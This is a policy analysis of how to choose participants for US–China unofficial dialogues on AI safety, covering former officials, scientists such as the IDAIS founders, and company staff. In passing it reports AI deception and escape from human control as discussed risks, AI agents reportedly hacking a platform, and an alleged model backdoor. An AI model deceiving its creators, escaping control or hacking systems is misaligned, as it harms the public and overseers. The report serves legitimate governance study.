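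The Strategic Security Dialogue, an annual Track II series on wider security questions, brings officials in after the main discussions. At its fifteenth meeting, held in Guizhou, in south-western China, in October 2025, former officials and experts discussed Taiwan, cybersecurity and military relations off the record. The Americans then went to Beijing, where they met the executive vice foreign minister, a deputy head of the Communist Party's International Department and representatives of a military academy. They last met the US ambassador, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which organises the series with a Chinese foundation.

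In both cases serving officials could hear what the group had discussed without restraining the discussion. The Thailand arrangement is better for preparation, because officials can say in advance which questions would be useful to them. The Strategic Security Dialogue lets Americans speak directly to senior Chinese officials, so they don't have to rely entirely on Chinese participants to relay American views. A convener could combine the two by arranging briefings in both capitals, if both governments are willing.

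### Objections from inside government

Many officials would prefer such groups to stay away from their work, as George Shultz did when he was US Secretary of State from 1982 to 1989. In his foreword to *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*, Shultz recalled worrying that participants would get in the way of official diplomacy and confuse other countries about American policy, though he did not usually doubt their motives. More than once he had his staff tell a foreign government that the United States had nothing to do with a particular initiative.

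After leaving office, Shultz took part in some of these discussions and came to think that, done properly, they could complement official diplomacy. In 2011 he sponsored a meeting in California of an India–Pakistan dialogue on nuclear issues run by Peter Jones. Some of the participants had recently retired from very senior posts dealing with the same issues. Shultz found the discussions tough, even brutal, but the participants seemed eager to explore ideas that had been off limits to them in office. His account introduces Jones's book, which he had urged Jones to write, so it is probably generous. He also attributed his change of mind partly to being free of the day-to-day management of foreign policy, so a convener can't assume that the same experience would persuade a serving minister.

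Hass, a former White House official, has heard similar scepticism in government and since leaving it. When he put it to Edelman in the July 2026 conversation published by Brookings, Edelman replied that officials don't have time for hundred-hour dialogues or 50-page studies of every question. Unofficial groups do, he said, and governments keep "total deniability" about the results. Edelman had once worked in a UN group of governmental experts on cybersecurity, whose conclusions governments could likewise adopt or ignore. He claimed only that Track II might produce better ideas than official talks, not that it gives better access.

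Edelman's point about time is convincing, particularly for a technology that changes faster than most ministries can study it. A participant in the Thailand meeting went further, telling DefenseScoop that AI would probably not have been among the agreed results of the 2023 summit between Presidents Biden and Xi without Track II. This is plausible because officials need to feel comfortable with a subject before they recommend it to a president, but participants tend to think their own work mattered.

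Deniability protects a government from being committed to an idea, but it only partly answers Shultz's worry that foreigners would misread American policy. That risk grows with the participants' standing and access. A delegation headed by a recent under secretary, with appointments at the Pentagon before and after the meeting, can look very much like an official one.

It helps to state plainly that participants do not necessarily speak for their governments. Allen wrote in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen, 2020) that the results of the first three Brookings–Tsinghua meetings reflected the experts' views and not necessarily those of their governments. It also helps to tell one's own government about the meeting in advance, as the Thailand team did, so that no ambassador first hears of it from the other side. But officials may be tempted to use that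 conversation to send a message, and if a participant agrees to carry it, the government can no longer truthfully say that it had no part in the discussion.

### Whether an official should attend, observe or be briefed

For most AI dialogues, it is best to brief serving officials before and after but keep them out of the room, which protects both candour and deniability. But officials then hear conclusions without the argument behind them, and a participant who briefs them may unconsciously favour the parts he or she agreed with. Sending two participants who disagreed to the briefing would reduce this problem.

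Officials should attend when the group needs an answer that only they can give. For example, a group designing an incident alert might need to know which office would receive it outside working hours. An agency's technical specialist may be a better choice than a diplomat, because the specialist can answer factual questions without taking a position on policy.

If one government sends officials, the other should normally be able to do the same. The third China–US Track 1.5 Dialogue, held in Beijing in August 2026 with AI among several subjects, may have been uneven. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026), which summarises a Chinese state television report, lists Chinese government agencies and local authorities among the participants. It names the Asia Society, a private organisation, on the American side but mentions no American officials. If there were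 none, the Chinese government could hear American views at first hand, while the US government had to rely on what private citizens reported. Such a meeting may still be useful to both sides, but American participants should expect to hear more official positions than they can offer in return.

Having an official observe silently is a compromise that often works badly. The official hears the whole argument, but participants will notice the note-taking and may speak less freely. It is usually better to invite the official to a final session, after the group has decided what to present. Participants should know about the visit from the start so that they don't feel ambushed.

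### Recent service and present access

Recent service is valuable mainly because contacts and knowledge go out of date, though at different speeds. An officer who retired in 2020 may still understand very well how a headquarters handles an accident, but left before the release of ChatGPT and never dealt in office with the kind of models that now worry both governments. Ten years out of office may not matter for someone explaining how an institution works, but two or three years is a more sensible limit for someone who can brief the people now responsible for AI. These figures are rules of thumb, as there seems to be no study that compares participants by how long ago they left office.

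A former official can also have left government too recently. Someone who resigned last month may still be defending last year's decisions, and the other side may suspect that the resignation changed little. After a change of party, the new government may trust a recently departed appointee less than a career officer who retired five years ago. An American delegation should therefore include people whom each party will listen to. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue began under the first Trump administration and continued through Biden's and into Trump's second, so a delegation with friends in only one party would have spent years with few people in government willing to listen.

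Past rank is a poor guide to present access. Former ministers can usually get a meeting, but it may be only a courtesy. A former deputy director may achieve more by phoning an old assistant who now runs the relevant office. In June 2025 China's vice-president, Han Zheng, received the American members of a high-level Track II dialogue. *Chinese VP Han Zheng meets US delegation* (Global Times, 2025) reports that he hoped the dialogue would improve American understanding of China and help keep relations stable. The reception was impressive for private citizens, but it does not show that any Chinese ministry studied their proposals.

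A convener can gauge a candidate's current access to officials by asking whom they have briefed in the past six months and who requested each meeting. It is a better sign if officials asked for advice than if they merely accepted a visit. The convener can also check discreetly with someone in the ministry, since people tend to overestimate how much their former colleagues want to hear from them. The most direct test is to ask the candidate to arrange a briefing before the dialogue begins. If no relevant official will spend half an hour explaining which questions matter, officials are unlikely to make time to hear the results afterwards.

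The test is harder to apply to Chinese candidates, because an American convener will seldom know which office matters or whether a senior figure still has influence there. The Chinese host can judge this much better. The convener can ask which office would receive a candidate's account of the meeting and whether that office deals with AI, rather than whether the candidate is "well connected".

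## Eminent scientists as the centre of a dialogue

Some conveners build a dialogue around a few scientists known throughout the field and rely on their reputations to attract the other participants. The leading example in AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), whose founders include two winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. This approach dates back to the Pugwash conferences on nuclear weapons, which began in 1957.

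### What an eminent scientist brings

Eminent scientists keep their standing when governments change. Colin Kahl probably lost contacts at the Pentagon when the presidency changed hands, but Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks and later a Nobel Prize, is equally famous under any administration. Scientific standing also counts for more abroad than a general's rank or a former minister's title.

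Scientists from rival states can usually talk to each other without much preparation. Researchers in Beijing and Berkeley read the same papers, so they can start by debating what an experimental result means. Many have also worked in the same places. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award in 2000, taught at American universities for almost three decades before moving to Tsinghua in 2004. Zhang Ya-Qin, another IDAIS founder, worked at Microsoft before becoming president of the Chinese technology company Baidu.

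Famous participants attract others. A young researcher will rarely turn down an invitation from Yao, and a company head may come partly for the chance to meet a Nobel laureate.

Eminent scientists also attract the press. In October 2026, The News International ran the headline *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for global AI oversight* (2026). The letter it reported on, apparently *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), lists 420 people in alphabetical order, so the newspaper chose which two to name. Such attention is a nuisance for a group that wants to meet quietly, because people notice when a Nobel laureate travels to Beijing.

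### Pugwash and the ideal of the scientist without a country

In 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein issued an appeal that warned of nuclear war and asked scientists to meet and discuss it. The signatories said they were speaking as human beings rather than as members of any nation or creed. Two years later the industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for a meeting of 22 scientists from ten countries in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Seven came from the United States, three from the Soviet Union and one, the physicist Zhou Peiyuan, from China.

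The founders of Pugwash believed that scientists could discuss weapons more honestly than diplomats because they belonged to an international community used to judging claims by evidence. This was partly a myth, because participants on both sides had ties to their governments. Jerome Wiesner and Walt Rostow attended the Pugwash conference in Moscow at the end of 1960 and were working in the Kennedy White House a few weeks later. Soviet participants had much closer ties. They worked for the Academy of Sciences, a state institution, and needed the Communist Party's approval to travel. Soviet physicists took a risk that American professors did not when they contradicted their government's position in front of foreigners.

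The myth was still useful because it gave both governments a reason to let their scientists attend without appearing to negotiate. It also gave the participants a polite way to disagree, since one physicist can question another's figures without accusing anyone of repeating propaganda.

Because of the Soviet participants' position, Western scientists often had to guess whether they were hearing a personal opinion or an agreed line. But a Soviet scientist who was persuaded by an argument could take it to people with influence. At the 1964 conference in Udaipur, India, the Americans Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued that defences against ballistic missiles would push each side to build more missiles. Soviet participants resisted the argument at first, and so did the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, when American leaders made it to him in 1967. In 1972 the two countries signed a treaty limiting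 such defences.

Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, a magazine article that compares IDAIS with Pugwash, credits the Pugwash conferences with influence on arms control treaties. The missile defence case makes this believable, although American officials were by then making the same argument directly, and nobody can say how much the scientists added. The comparison is also weakened by the fact that AI scientists have to persuade companies as well as governments. In 1957 governments owned all the weapons under discussion, so persuading them was enough.

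### IDAIS from Oxford to London

Yao, Zhang, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, convened the first IDAIS meeting at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. Bengio is the other Turing Award winner among the founders. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives the meeting's dates as 18–20 October 2023. The statement seems to have come out on 31 October, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit.

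The founders lend their names and choose the direction, while a small organisation called the Safe AI Forum does most of the organising. It began inside FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, and became independent in the second half of 2024, according to FAR.AI's page *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. Another FAR.AI page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, states that the Forum takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, which matters because the meetings recommend rules for those laboratories.

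The second meeting took place in Beijing in March 2024. On the first day the scientists and some governance experts agreed on "red lines", things that no AI system should be able to do, such as copying or improving itself without human approval, deceiving its creators or helping to build weapons of mass destruction. On the second day they presented these to senior Chinese officials and company heads. The organisers reported that the officials were enthusiastic, which is encouraging but does not bind anyone to act.

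The Safe AI Forum held the third meeting in Venice that September with the Berggruen Institute, a think tank. This time policymakers and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, joined on the second day. The forum held the fourth meeting in Shanghai in July 2025 with the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where Yao is dean. The scientists discussed deception by AI systems and again met Chinese officials and executives afterwards.

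The signatory lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* show how the group changed over these four meetings. The division by occupation below is approximate because several people could fit in more than one column.

| Meeting | Signatories | Technical researchers | Policy, law and governance | Company heads, investors and Forum staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
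| Oxford, 2023 | 19 | 14 | 4 | 1 |
| Beijing, 2024 | 24 | 15 | 5 | 4 |
| Venice, 2024 | 31 | 16 | 11 | 4 |
| Shanghai, 2025 | 32 | 15 | 12 | 5 |

The number of technical researchers hardly changed, while the policy group tripled. Early additions included Fu Ying, of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor of public policy. The statements changed too. In Venice the participants proposed emergency agreements between states and ways of verifying what developers claim about safety, neither of which computer scientists can settle alone. The organisers have not said whether the new participants caused the change or came because of it.

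Some of the additions could also help with transfer. Two signatories in Shanghai worked at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which Concordia AI's *Special Edition* describes as important in China for safety evaluation, standards and policy advice. One signatory in Venice, Ong Chen Hui, was a serving Singaporean official, so that meeting was strictly Track 1.5.

A statement's signatories can differ from the meeting's attendees. Hinton signed the Beijing statement in March 2024, but Concordia AI believes that his July 2025 trip to China was his first, so he probably joined the earlier meeting remotely or only endorsed its text. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, attended the Shanghai meeting but is not listed as a signatory, although two of his laboratory's researchers are. A convener who wants to know who shaped a statement should ask who was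 present when the group drafted it.

The four founders met again in London in April 2026, at a fifth meeting that the Safe AI Forum ran with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that the meeting was about AI-enabled attacks on society. The signatories predicted that people with very little technical capacity would obtain some state-level means of cyberattack within a year, and warned that biological misuse would soon follow.

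It was also more detailed than a typical public appeal. The full text, in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), calls on governments and developers to set cyber-capability thresholds that would trigger testing before release and, where necessary, a delay. It proposes a legal compact to back these thresholds, on the grounds that voluntary promises are insufficient. It also assigns the United States and China a particular responsibility for coordination.

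The aim that Bessent set for the official talks in May, keeping powerful models from non-state actors, is close to the concern in the London statement. This is weak evidence of influence, because Tsinghua did not post the text until 27 May, after Bessent had spoken, and American officials had plenty of other reasons to worry about hackers.

### Where fame is a poor guide

A great computer scientist may have poor judgement about policy. Yao won the Turing Award for work on the theory of computation, and Bengio and Hinton for neural networks. Neither field covers which agency could enforce a delay on a model's release, or whether a legislature would vote for it. The London agenda included the defence of hospitals and power grids and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which are even further from the founders' own fields. An expert in one subject can easily sound just as sure about another,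 and a junior official may not feel able to object.

Adding policy specialists, as IDAIS did, largely addresses this if they help write the recommendations, but achieves much less if they join after the text is finished. Their help lets the scientists concentrate on what they know best, such as whether a proposed test could detect the danger it targets.

Senior scientists may also be far from the technical work. Hinton left Google in 2023 and Zhang left Baidu in 2019. Yao, Bengio and Russell have spent most of their careers in universities, and the companies that build the most capable models publish only part of what they learn. This distance can help, since a professor with no company to protect can say openly that a company's safety tests are poor. Some senior scientists also keep up through other work. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence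 by a large international group of experts. But reading about a model's failures is different from recent experience of testing for them.

The third weakness is that the same few people are involved in several projects. Russell, Yao and Zhang contributed to Bengio's report. They and Bengio sit on the steering committee of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), together with Xue and Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who have both signed IDAIS statements. When the report, the consensus and the IDAIS statements agree, a minister may think that three separate groups reached the same conclusion, although some of the same people worked on all three.

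The overlap does some good, because people who have argued through a question in one forum don't have to start again in the next. But it also makes several dialogues depend on the availability and, eventually, the health of a few people, and Yao and Hinton are in their late seventies. A convener can ask how many similar meetings a candidate already attends, and look elsewhere if the person would add only a familiar name. It is also worth asking each senior scientist to suggest a successor before the first round.

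### Pairing each senior scientist with a working researcher

Pairing each senior scientist with someone who works on current systems would partly remedy both distance and overlap. The senior scientist brings people to the meeting and gets its conclusions heard. The partner explains what the latest experiments found and can tell when a recommendation relies on a test that no longer works. Ideally, the partner has run safety tests on recent models within the past year.

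IDAIS already has something similar, though the organisers have not described it as a policy. He Tianxing and Xu Wei, who both work at Yao's institutes, signed the Shanghai statement with him. So did Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at the American company Anthropic, and Chen Xin, a doctoral student in Zurich who had also signed in Oxford and Venice.

A partner from the senior scientist's own institute will find it easy to cooperate with the scientist, but may be reluctant to contradict them in front of foreigners. A researcher from another institution will probably speak more freely. If the senior scientist insists on bringing a colleague, the convener can at least give the colleague a separate slot on the agenda, so that the colleague is expected to speak and doesn't seem to be interrupting.

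Pairs also use up seats. In a delegation of ten, two pairs leave six places for former officials, lawyers and others. One pair on each side is usually enough for a small dialogue. A second senior scientist is worth a seat mainly when the group plans a public statement, because the extra name will help the statement get noticed.

### Fame abroad and access at home

Scientists often impress audiences abroad more than they impress their own governments. On 30 April 2026 Xue and Zeng Yi, another Chinese IDAIS signatory, spoke about existential risk from AI at a public meeting on Capitol Hill. Senator Bernie Sanders convened the meeting, according to Tsinghua University's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026). The invitation shows that a senator outside the majority wanted to hear them, but not who listens to them in Beijing. Better evidence of Xue's influence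 there is that he has chaired an expert committee that the Chinese government set up to advise on AI governance.

Eminent scientists' access to officials in the other country also calls for caution. During his July 2025 visit to China, Hinton met a vice minister of science and technology and, with Yao and others, the Shanghai party secretary Chen Jining, a member of China's 24-member Politburo. But hosts have their own reasons for receiving famous guests. When the Chinese government backed an association to represent the country's AI safety experts abroad, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought it was mostly seeking a place in global discussions. Meeting Chen also did not increase Hinton's influence in Washington or Ottawa.

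Leaders may consult a scientist whom foreigners barely know. In April 2025 Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed the Politburo on AI. That July, Concordia AI reports, he warned in a speech that systems that direct their own training could escape human control. Concordia AI knew of no earlier public remarks by him on such risks. His name is on none of the first four IDAIS statements. A convener searching by prizes and citations would probably have missed him, but would have found him quickly by checking who briefs the leadership.

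Honours need the same careful reading. President Xi wrote to Yao in June 2024 to praise his two decades of teaching at Tsinghua. The letter clearly shows Yao's high standing in China, and officials would presumably take his call because of it. But it was about education and research, so it doesn't show that anyone consults him about dangerous models.

As with former officials, the best sign is that the government asked for the scientist's advice, but the convener should also check that the request concerned AI risk. It helps to ask for a case in which officials asked a follow-up question, since that suggests somebody read the first answer. It also helps to check what the scientist has published in their own language. A Chinese professor who warns of catastrophe in English at conferences but never in Chinese may be telling foreigners what they like to hear, or may have found that the subject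 is unwelcome at home. Either way, the professor is less likely to carry the group's conclusions to a ministry.

A convener who builds an American delegation around the best-known Western scientists in IDAIS needs at least one other participant whom the current US administration will see. Of those scientists, Hinton and Bengio live in Canada and only Russell works in the United States. Bengio and Russell testified to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023, but under the previous president. Published accounts of the IDAIS meetings describe sessions with Chinese officials in Beijing and Shanghai, but no comparable session with American officials.

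## Staff of frontier AI companies

Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose systems, employ most of the people who run safety tests on the newest models. Company staff are more important in AI safety dialogues than weapons designers were in nuclear ones, because an engineer who is persuaded of something at a dialogue may be able to change the tests for the next model within weeks of returning home.

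In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) uses the term "expertise-authority gap" for the split between outside experts' knowledge and governments' power to act.

Companies have already made safety promises that no treaty required. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, January 2025) described Chinese and Western promises as growing more alike, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* reported that 17 Chinese companies had endorsed a set of safety commitments. The people who know whether a company keeps its promises are mostly its own staff. Companies find it harder to check one another than to make promises. According to *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. Such an arrangement will be harder still between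 an American and a Chinese company.

### The Geneva meetings of 2023

The Shaikh Group, which mediates mainly in conflict regions such as the Middle East, convened two meetings on AI in Geneva in July and October 2023. The meetings stayed secret until the Financial Times reported on them in January 2024. Firstpost's *US-based AI companies like OpenAI, Anthropic have been secretly engaging with Chinese* (2024) is the fullest summary of the Financial Times story.

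The American companies OpenAI and Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere sent scientists and policy experts to the talks. The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua University and other state-backed institutions. ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu reportedly did not take part. Google DeepMind knew about the talks but did not attend. The group discussed AI's risks and how to encourage investment in safety research. It planned to move on to technical proposals for aligning AI systems with laws and social norms.

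Accounts of the governments' role differ. Firstpost reports that the meetings had support from the White House and from British and Chinese officials, whereas Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies* mentions only that the organisers briefed these governments beforehand. That difference would matter to a company lawyer deciding whether to let an employee attend. The talks' influence is also unclear. Firstpost credits them with contributing to the UN Security Council's debate on AI in July 2023 and to the British summit that November. Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'* says participants discussed proposals from those two events, so the events may have influenced the talks instead. All these accounts rely on the same newspaper story, on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere and Tsinghua declined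 to comment.

One participant told the Financial Times that international standards on AI safety would be impossible without agreement among the groups taking part. But the big Chinese companies that would have to apply those standards were absent. A Western researcher who heard a good idea in Geneva could try it at work the following week, while a Tsinghua professor would first have had to persuade a company or a ministry. The Western staff could also describe what happens when a safety test delays a product launch, but the Chinese side probably had nobody who could say whether the same happens at Baidu. Chinese participants may also have wondered whether proposals that three Western companies liked would be equally good for Chinese ones.

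The imbalance may have been smaller than it looks. The published accounts don't name the "state-backed institutions", and some such institutions build models themselves. In the month of the second meeting, Guest and colleagues described the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which the central and city governments fund, as one of the leading developers. The reason for the three companies' absence is also unknown. The organisers may not have invited them, or the companies may have decided that a university could speak to foreigners at less risk.

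### Chinese developers in later dialogues

Some Chinese companies have since moved closer to taking part. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, note that the statement from the scientists' IDAIS meeting in Beijing in March 2024 had some corporate signatories. In May 2026, Fu Hongyu, who directs the AI governance centre at Alibaba's research institute, joined a podcast with guests whom CISS's *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026) introduces as having extensive Track II experience. They discussed, among other things, what industry can contribute first-hand. But Fu's title suggests a policy research role, and there is little public evidence that Chinese engineers who train or test models take part in these dialogues.

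In other contacts, as in Geneva, Western companies have met Chinese academics or safety specialists. According to Concordia AI, speakers from Anthropic and xAI took part in a forum that Tsinghua and a Hong Kong university organised in December 2023. In October 2026, Concordia AI sent a delegation to OpenAI's headquarters, where it briefed technical staff and other employees (Maxwell, 2026, *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks*).

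The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2026) records an October 2025 meeting in Beijing, part of a long-running series. Participants called for a high-level dialogue on loss of control over AI, made up of leading laboratories and safety experts, and for AI companies to join such dialogues generally. Yet the delegation lists include no frontier AI developer on either side. The Americans included people from an insurance group, a private equity firm, a consultancy and a trade association, while many of the Chinese industry participants worked in chips and electronics.

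The lists lend some support to the complaint that industry has too few seats in these dialogues, though the complaint fits Chinese developers much better than American ones. In *The U.S.-China AI Dialogue Would Benefit From More Stakeholders*, a June 2024 commentary published by the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Xu and Sun argued that this shortage leads participants to focus on geopolitics and neglect technical matters such as testing protocols. They gave no figures, and the Geneva meetings are an obvious exception on the Western side.

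### Researchers, policy staff and executives

"Someone from OpenAI" is too vague for a guest list, because a company's employees differ as much as a government's. The table gives rough judgements about a typical person in each role.

| Role | Knows | May say | Can commit to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher | How tests work, where they fail and how recent models behaved | Published results and general lessons, but little about unreleased models | Changes in his or her own team's work |
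| Policy staff | The company's promises, its dealings with regulators and who decides what | The company's position, often in detail | Taking a proposal to the executives |
| Executive | Strategy, and what the company might give up | More than the others, though any remark may reach the press | Company policy, within limits set by the board and the law |

Safety researchers are nearly always the best choice when the dialogue has a technical purpose. Policy staff, like serving officials, know their employer's position well and tend to repeat it. They are more useful when the group wants to know whether a company could accept a rule, or who inside the company would have to approve it.

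Executives can speak for their companies in a way that other staff cannot. On 23 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, spoke to the UN Security Council. Altman said that OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. A researcher who said this in a closed meeting would be guessing. But people who can address the Security Council hardly need a Track II dialogue to get a hearing. Corporate leaders also took part in the international AI meetings of summer 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. An executive's presence may also discourage the company's researchers from speaking. A convener who wants a joint commitment from several companies should invite executives to a short final session and leave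 the earlier days to their staff.

### What an employer will allow

An employee normally needs the company's permission to discuss work with people from a rival country, and the company has two reasons to hesitate. Guest and Williams call the first proliferation, the spread of knowledge about how to build systems with dangerous uses. The second is unintended capabilities disclosure, which means revealing how good the existing systems are. They define such disclosure mainly as a worry for governments but expect companies to share it.

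The second is harder to guard against. A researcher can keep every technical method secret and still give something away by mentioning which areas the company is investing in. Some participants may also disclose things deliberately to build trust. A company that understands this will probably give its employee a list of forbidden subjects, which limits candour much as a ministry's instructions do.

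Before confirming the invitation, the convener should ask the company which topics the employee may discuss. An employee who can discuss only published work may still be worth inviting, because papers seldom explain what went wrong during the research, but one who must clear every answer with a colleague probably isn't. If the company wants to send a lawyer or policy manager to monitor the employee, the convener can suggest that the company approve the agenda in advance instead.

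Inviting staff to attend without their employer's knowledge is a bad idea, because they could lose their jobs and the company would be unlikely to cooperate again. Former employees don't need permission, but they are usually still bound by confidentiality agreements, and their knowledge of current models goes out of date within months.

Companies also worry about who will find out that they took part. Xiao wants meetings, online or in third countries, where experts can disagree openly without political, regulatory or reputational consequences for themselves or their companies. Keeping participants' names confidential helps, but newspapers reported on the Geneva meetings six months after the first one. A company should therefore send someone only if it could defend the decision publicly.

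### Commercial interest, leaks and the public

Even an honest employee may favour rules that suit the employer. Roytburg observes that the extensive testing, verification and coordinated pace of development that OpenAI and Anthropic advocate are easiest for a few well-funded companies to manage. By contrast, Clement Delangue, who heads the AI platform Hugging Face, told the Security Council that open models make companies safer. When OpenAI's agents hacked the platform in July, his team could not use closed American models for defence because of their safeguards, so it turned to an open Chinese model. Hugging Face's business, however, depends on open models.

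In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary, Singer (2026) recommends using the companies' expertise while staying aware of their interests. He was writing about official talks but also convenes Track II dialogues. He notes that the Shanghai AI Laboratory developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said the results resembled his company's. Few people outside Anthropic could have made that comparison, which shows why the companies' expertise is useful.

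To account for participants' interests, a convener should invite companies that disagree. If one participant's employer sells access to closed models, another's should release models that anyone can download. Each delegation also needs an expert who has no ties to any developer and knows enough to challenge both companies' staff, and company staff should be in the minority. Among candidates from the same company, a good choice is someone who has publicly supported a safety measure that would cost the employer money.

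Guest and colleagues also expect people who build AI to be drawn to its potential, and they have repeatedly seen others react to warnings about powerful AI partly by wanting to develop it faster. A dialogue with many developers could therefore encourage the race it was meant to slow, which is another reason to keep company staff in the minority.

To prevent leaks of technical knowledge, Guest and colleagues advise organisers to forbid sharing technical specifics, choose participants likely to follow that rule, and consider leaving out researchers who work directly on making models more capable. But safety work and capability work overlap. Guest and Williams give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. This method makes a model easier to control but also more useful, so a safety researcher who explained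 it well could help a rival build a better product.

The danger is easy to exaggerate, because a researcher who wants to share an idea can usually publish it. Guest and colleagues acknowledge this, but accept that a meeting might draw out unpublished information. It is sensible to choose people who can contribute what the meeting needs without discussing secrets. For example, someone who organises safety tests can explain how to run an outside audit, or how to set up a "red team" that tries to make a model misbehave. Singer would exclude discussion of the prompts that testers use to extract sensitive data and of the specialist knowledge that developers feed into models in fields such as biology. A candidate whose expertise is mainly in either area could contribute little without breaking these rules.

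The last objection is that companies may end up speaking for the public. Their staff answer to an employer, and no voter chose them. They can't speak for their industry either. Roytburg notes that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg publicly disagreed with Amodei and Altman that same week. People in other countries also have a stake. Pakistan's foreign minister warned the Security Council that safety measures must not become a way of denying technology to others.

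A convener can treat company staff as expert witnesses. An engineer might report that a test misses one dangerous answer in fifty. Everyone in the room should then consider whether society should accept that failure rate. People whose work is to protect the public, such as former regulators, should have their own seats and should draft any recommendation about how much risk is acceptable. For the same reason, a company employee should not lead a national delegation.

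### The distillation dispute and who can still come

Bringing American and Chinese developers together has become harder since 2025. The most damaging dispute is over distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. After the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model in 2026, people in Washington argued over whether Chinese companies had used distillation to copy the abilities of leading American models. Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions against Chinese AI companies, and China's commerce ministry accused the United States of double standards.

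Suspicion between China and the United States is mutual. Xiao reports that Alibaba banned its staff from using Anthropic's Claude at work after China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in it. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* thinks Beijing is increasingly preoccupied with leaks of technology and know-how. Maxwell reports that the Trump administration is considering disclosure requirements for American companies that use Chinese models.

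The companies' statements about China can also hinder dialogue. Paul Triolo, a consultant who was on the American delegation in Beijing in October 2025, criticised an Anthropic policy memo that favoured tougher restrictions. According to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*, he argued that portraying Chinese progress as the product of illicit extraction and loopholes would make technical safety dialogue harder. Anthropic may be right about the security risk, but its researchers will have to answer for the memo in any meeting with Chinese colleagues, whether or not they agree with it.

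There seems to be no public case of a company keeping someone away from a dialogue because of distillation, so its effect on attendance can only be inferred. An American company that accuses a Chinese one of theft will probably hesitate to send researchers to meet its staff. If the US Treasury imposed sanctions, lawyers would have to review the guest list first. A Chinese company might fear that its engineers would be interrogated, and some of them already need permission to travel. However, Lim and Kok report that the governments agreed to keep talking about AI safety despite the accusations, and OpenAI received Concordia AI's delegation a month later.

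A researcher who tests models for dangerous behaviour is easier to bring than someone who trains models or investigates distillation for an American company, because only the tester has a plausible reason to meet a foreign counterpart. Chinese participants might also reasonably suspect a distillation investigator of gathering evidence. The convener should tell both companies in writing that the meeting will not discuss distillation, and check with them again a few weeks beforehand in case new sanctions or accusations have changed their minds.

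If developers from the two countries still can't meet, the convener can talk to them separately. *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues, 2025) compares more than 40 policy and company documents from the two countries and suggests that international industry groups either include Chinese companies or set up a separate track with them, particularly for work on content provenance. Methods for showing where a picture or text came from reveal little about how to build a better model. An organisation that both sides trust could carry questions and answers between the separate meetings. This is slow, and the engineers couldn't question one another directly, but it would bring in the Chinese developers who were missing in Geneva.

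## Matching counterparts across American and Chinese institutions

A participant's counterpart is the person on the other side whose role, seniority or expertise is closest to their own. Close matches help because people in very different jobs tend to exchange general views rather than question each other in detail. Matching by title is easiest, but it is unreliable because the American and Chinese systems are so different.

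In the official talks, Treasury Secretary Bessent negotiates with Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who oversees trade talks with the United States, rather than with China's finance minister, his equivalent by title. China's finance ministry has little to do with AI policy, although one of its vice ministers reportedly helped to set up the dialogue, according to Sheehan's guide to the Chinese bureaucracy, *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* A US official told Curi and Caputo (*Scoop*, 2026) that Bessent was a sensible choice because he and the US trade representative already led on China. Bessent and He are therefore well matched as economic negotiators, but the talks now go well beyond economics. On 20 November Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should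 involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026), but neither Bessent nor He runs a ministry that could carry this out.

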